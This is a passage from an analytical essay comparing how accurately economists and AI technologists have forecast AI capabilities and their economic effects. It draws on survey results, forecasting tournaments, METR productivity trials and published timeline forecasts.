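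The forecasts for 2045–2049 have the opposite problem, because respondents were told what AI could do in 2030 but had to imagine the next fifteen years for themselves. None of the scenarios describes an intelligence explosion. In the rapid-progress scenario, AI can shorten research projects from years to days, but the description doesn't include AI using this ability to improve itself or specify whether progress continues after 2030. One respondent might assume that AI stays at its 2030 level, while another assumes that it becomes thousands of times more capable. The survey would then count their disagreement about AI as disagreement about its economic effects.

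In *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor, who took part as a superforecaster, reports the answers they gave to equivalent questions on the FRI's other panel. They gave rapid progress a probability of 49% and predicted growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050. The scenarios had little effect on that growth forecast. The blogger expected machines to replace most human labour during the 2030s under either moderate or rapid progress, with a difference of a couple of years. They differed from the other respondents mostly in their view of the period after 2030, and the survey didn't ask what AI would be able to do then.

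Bayesian Investor suspects that many respondents imagined AI progress stopping around 2030. The post also quotes an economist who expected growth to be fastest while firms were adopting AI and to fall once most industries had finished. The survey asked about 2025–2029 and 2045–2049 but not the years between, so someone with this view could expect a huge boom in the 2030s and still give a modest forecast for the late 2040s.

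### Anchoring and who answered

The survey may also have pushed people towards similar answers. It prominently displayed past growth rates beside the growth question, which Karger and colleagues suggest may have tied the forecasts too closely to history. The instructions for the scenario question also gave preliminary results from an earlier survey, in which experts expected 22% of a future panel to choose the rapid scenario and 48% the moderate one. The economists then gave the moderate scenario an average of 47%. This may be a coincidence, but people shown an average tend to move their answers towards it. That would make disagreement about capability look smaller than it is.

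About 3% of the experts contacted completed the survey, and the rate was lower among people working in AI. The blogger Bayesian Investor points out that the researchers listed 2,209 industry professionals, before removing duplicates, and only 30 took part. He or she suggests that employees who saw the least impact from AI may have been the most willing to give up a day for a survey. That worry is reasonable, but we don't know which way the missing answers would have moved the results. On the other FRI panel, which had 126 AI experts, the median forecast for 2045–2049 under rapid progress was 6%, slightly above the 5.3% in the main survey and still far from explosive.

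The economists weren't perfectly representative of their profession either. Only two came from the group of well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates, that the researchers had tried to recruit. Those who took part were younger and more often European than the economists invited. Karger and colleagues gave more weight to underrepresented groups, which lowered the economists' growth forecast for 2045–2049 under rapid progress from 4.0% to 3.5%. This adjustment, which the researchers applied only to economists, accounts for about a quarter of the gap between economists and AI experts in the headline results.

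The result still has some value despite these problems, because a poor sample of AI company staff can't explain why the economists disagreed so much with one another about the effects of the same scenario. The result is fairly good evidence about how these economists think about the next few years, but much weaker evidence about why mid-century forecasts range from 2% to 30%.

### Would accepting the technologists' forecast settle it?

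If the economists had adopted the AI experts' average probability of rapid progress, 16% instead of 14%, their expected growth for 2025–2029 would have risen by about 0.02 percentage points. If they had been certain of rapid progress, it would have risen by a little under one percentage point. Accepting a technologist's forecast of AI progress would therefore resolve almost none of the dispute about explosive growth.

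The debate between Clancy and Besiroglu is another example. Both assumed that AI could do most or all human tasks but still disagreed widely about the odds of explosive growth. More accurate forecasts of AI capability wouldn't have resolved their disagreement.

In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most tasks, but most models of explosive growth need machines to do nearly all of them. An economist who accepted a forecast that machines would be able to do nearly all tasks, and expected firms to use them, would find it much harder to defend 3.5% growth. Hardly any human work would be left to slow growth, so the economist would have to identify another bottleneck, such as regulation, scarce materials or a lack of demand.

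Adoption may not be a purely economic question either. Bayesian Investor argues that the slow spread of past technologies becomes a poor guide once AI can start and run companies. A new company staffed mostly by AI would have little to reorganise, and could take customers from older firms that were still deciding what to do. It would still need premises, licences and buyers who trusted it. How much faster adoption could become depends on how well AI can manage a business without help, so an economist who combines someone else's capability forecast with the adoption speed of electricity may be making inconsistent assumptions.

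A better test would give respondents a scenario that continues beyond 2030. For example, they could be told to assume that AI does all AI research by 2032 and that robots can do every physical job by 2040, then asked to predict adoption and growth in each period. If economists still predicted 3.5% growth, we'd know they disagreed with technologists about the economy. If their forecasts jumped to 20% or 30%, Cunningham would have been largely right about the long run.

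## Whose forecasts have been more accurate?

Economists have good reason to defer to technologists on AI capability only if technologists forecast it better. The record is short, and hardly anyone has asked both groups the same question and then compared their forecasts with what happened. Forecasts of what AI can do also have a different record from forecasts of its effects, such as jobs lost or time saved, and accuracy in one is weak evidence of skill at the other.

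### What AI would be able to do

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. The most surprising result was that AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for school pupils, in July 2025.

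| What happened | Probability from specialists | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Both groups thought all four outcomes unlikely, but the specialists were less wrong. If the outcomes were independent, all four together would be about 65 times as likely under the specialists' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. But they are closer to a single event, because they all depended on better language models. The ratio of the average probabilities, 24.6% and 9.7%, is only 2.5.

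The specialists' lead on AI looks less like better judgement once the climate questions are included. Specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Specialists also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. Superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology.

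Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individually, neither specialists nor superforecasters beat a simple rule that extends the current trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no relation between people's accuracy on these questions and their views of long-term risks, so being right about the olympiad does not obviously make someone a better guide to superintelligence.

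Researchers who publish at the main AI conferences have changed their forecasts substantially. In a large 2022 survey, their combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT, the date was 2047. These dates aren't precise technical estimates, because they depend heavily on how the question is worded. When the 2023 survey asked about every occupation instead of every task, the answer was 2116, which is 69 years later, even though an occupation is just a collection of tasks.

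The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has also underestimated the pace of AI progress on some early questions. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts in August and September 2025, including 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry and 60 economists. The median expert gave a 60% chance that, by 2040, AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). An AI-assisted proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, came about 14 months after the survey. If we spread the 60% evenly over the years to 2040, the chance of AI helping to solve one so soon was about 5%.

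One unlikely event doesn't prove much, but the panel made a similar error with time horizons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts made between 20 April and 11 May. At the start of that period, the best model could complete software tasks that take humans 1.5 hours with 80% success. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

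A rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December implies a doubling about every seven months. That was METR's original estimate, which it had already replaced with much shorter ones in January. The median expert also expected a horizon of eight hours at 80% success by 2030. Starting from the May result, even a doubling every seven months would reach eight hours by about March 2027. The panel could have done better without inside knowledge of AI companies by extending the trend in METR's latest chart.

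Some technologists have instead overestimated the pace of progress. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described a detailed scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, though their median dates were somewhat later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the scenario's quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace in its first year. By July 2026 they had raised this estimate to about 75%.

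The scenario's clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% at the time of the forecast to 85% by mid-2025. The actual figure was 74.5%. The forecasters graded their own predictions, but they published each one with its outcome, which few forecasters on any side of this debate have done.

Economists rarely forecast capability directly. In one famous attempt, a 2004 book by Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that would be very hard for computers. They found it hard to imagine anyone writing down the rules a driver follows. Six years later, Google revealed that its experimental cars had driven 140,000 miles with only occasional human help. The cars could learn part of the job from data, so nobody had to write down all the rules. Economists outside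 the field were poorly placed to predict this.

### What would happen as a result

Technologists then greatly overestimated how fast the same cars would spread. In April 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla began a small paid service in Austin in June 2025, with a company employee in each car. Waymo, Google's sister company, began carrying passengers in cars with no driver well before that, but it expanded one city at a time.

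Geoffrey Hinton made a similar mistake about medicine. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would be better at the job within five years. In 2025, American hospitals were short of radiologists and offered a record number of training places. Hinton has since said that he was talking only about reading images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. Software became very good at finding particular abnormalities on scans. But radiologists also talk to other doctors, perform procedures and take legal responsibility for a diagnosis, so better image reading did not remove the need for them.

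In March 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and essentially all of it within a year. The prediction failed for the software industry as a whole. In February 2026, METR (2026) put Claude Code's share of commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, at about 4%. That figure leaves out other AI tools and code pasted in from chatbots, so AI's true share was certainly higher. The prediction was much closer to the truth at Amodei's own company, where Claude was writing over 80% of the code by June 2026.

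We can't infer a success rate from these examples, since people remember predictions like Hinton's because they failed. Technologists have also been right about economic effects that looked far-fetched. *AI 2027* predicted that OpenAI's annualised revenue would reach $18 billion in 2025, and it reached about $20 billion. In a separate survey that Lifland and Kokotajlo cite, forecasters underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. *AI 2027* was therefore too optimistic about a coding test and slightly too pessimistic about revenue, the reverse of what the stories about radiologists and robotaxis would suggest.

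Economists have also underestimated the effects of technology. Paul Krugman wrote in 1998 that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had. He was wrong about the technology but less wrong about the growth statistics, since American productivity growth slowed after the mid-2000s.

### A forecast that both groups made

METR's 2025 developer trial is one of the few cases in which economists and machine-learning experts forecast the same measurable effect. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial. The 16 programmers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years, listed 246 real tasks. For nearly all of these, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI.

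Thirty-four economists and 54 machine-learning experts read a description of the trial and predicted its result. More accurate predictions earned more money. The table shows the average predictions, converted to minutes for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Programmers' own forecast | 76 |
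| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

AI made the programmers slower. The size of the effect is uncertain (the 95% confidence interval for the extra time runs from 2% to 39%), but every forecast was far outside that range. Knowing how the technology worked did not help forecasters predict its effect on productivity. Even the programmers, after weeks of using the tools, still believed that AI had saved them time.

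The programmers knew their projects extremely well, and those projects averaged more than a million lines of code. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. They misjudged how useful AI was overall, but they predicted quite well which tasks would take longest, and AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to help most.

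The result applies to a particular kind of expert using the tools of early 2025, and Becker and colleagues warned that better AI could soon reverse it. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Programmers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though both confidence intervals include zero.

METR considers even this very weak evidence, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Those were probably the tasks where AI saved the most time, so the true saving is probably larger than the measured one. The forecast of a 39% saving may have been roughly right but a year early, though nobody has the data to confirm that.

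Asking people avoids this problem but brings back the one that the first trial exposed. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically said that AI made them three times as fast. Their median answers about the value of their work, rather than its speed, were between 1.4 and 2 times. The median respondent estimated that the gain in March 2025 had been 1.3 times, although the first trial had measured a slowdown at about that time in a different group of people. METR's own employees, who knew about the trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR could check the public work of two people who claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

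A newer design compares people using different AI models, so nobody has to give up AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot covered only one task, of a kind that suits AI well, but measurements like this could eventually replace much of the guesswork about how much AI speeds up research.

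### Who gains from a bold forecast?

AI companies have a reason to predict rapid progress, since investors are paying today for revenue they expect years from now. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes *The Economist* as saying that some of the grandest claims may come with "at least one eye on marketing". A prediction like Amodei's also helps sell a coding tool. But commercial incentives can't explain every bold forecast. The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, has no AI product to sell. Still, a dramatic forecast brings a small forecasting group far more attention than a dull one.

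Selection may explain the AI field's optimism better than financial incentives do. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to work on it, so the field's average opinion would be optimistic even if everyone were honest. The climate forecasts in the 2022 tournament fit that explanation. Selection doesn't make the optimists wrong, though. Someone who saw early that language models would keep improving had a good reason to join an AI company in 2019, and many people now in the field held an unusual opinion that turned out to be correct.

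Economists have the opposite incentive if their colleagues think less of anyone who takes explosive growth seriously. The METR trial is a small test of this, because it paid forecasters for accuracy and reported forecasts only by group. The economists expected slightly larger gains from AI than the machine-learning experts did. Many of the economists were PhD students, who may be bolder than senior professors, and predicting that a coding tool saves time isn't embarrassing. Still, their answers don't suggest that economists are naturally cautious about everything to do with AI.

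Murphy and colleagues report that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts fall far short of what the leaders of AI companies say about imminent superintelligence. The leaders have a motive to exaggerate, which is a reason to look for other evidence. Some of that evidence supports them, because the panel underestimated progress on mathematics and time horizons, as the leaders would have predicted. These errors make it hard to justify treating the panel as neutral and the difference as exaggeration.

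### Present forecasts of advanced AI

The leading forecasts are now more than twenty years apart. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's latest dates, which assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures come from its April and May survey.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
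| AI Futures Project | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Median expert | Most of the panel agree that AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
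| Median superforecaster | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |

The panel's milestone also requires the AI to be commercially available, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform those professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation. Over half the panel must agree that such a system exists, which could take a while after somebody builds one. But beating top experts is harder than beating the 90th percentile. The definitions could plausibly account for a few years of the difference, but not for more than twenty.

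The table also makes the panel look more optimistic than it is, because its dates assume the milestone will happen. The median expert gives it an 80% chance of happening before 2100. After accounting for the 20% chance that it doesn't, the date by which it is as likely as not to have happened moves from 2050 to roughly 2057. The experts' chance of seeing it by 2039 falls from 25% to 20%, while the AI Futures Project gives at least a 35% chance of something similar by 2028.

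The panel answered before the autumn's results in mathematics and before METR's assessment of Anthropic. That assessment was the biggest reason the AI Futures Project changed its dates. Lifland and colleagues took it to mean that AI was speeding up the company's overall progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even under their most aggressive model.

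An estimate that looks this unlikely in advance should raise some doubt about the estimate as well as the model. Suppose METR was ten times as likely to report a speed-up this large if it was real as if it wasn't. A prior probability of 4% should then rise to about 29%. METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a factor of ten may be too high. Lifland and colleagues mostly concluded that their model had been wrong. Simple extrapolations of other trends give that conclusion some independent support, since they put the first milestone between July 2027 and mid-2028. Some of those extrapolations rely on AI company employees' estimates of their own productivity, which people have overestimated before.

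The AI Futures Project's dates have also moved a great deal. According to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. By August he gave even odds that AI would surpass the best human researchers, a harder milestone, before 2029. By November he thought that would probably happen in 2027. Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is sensible, but a date that moves this far within a year could easily move again, in either direction, with a few more months of evidence.
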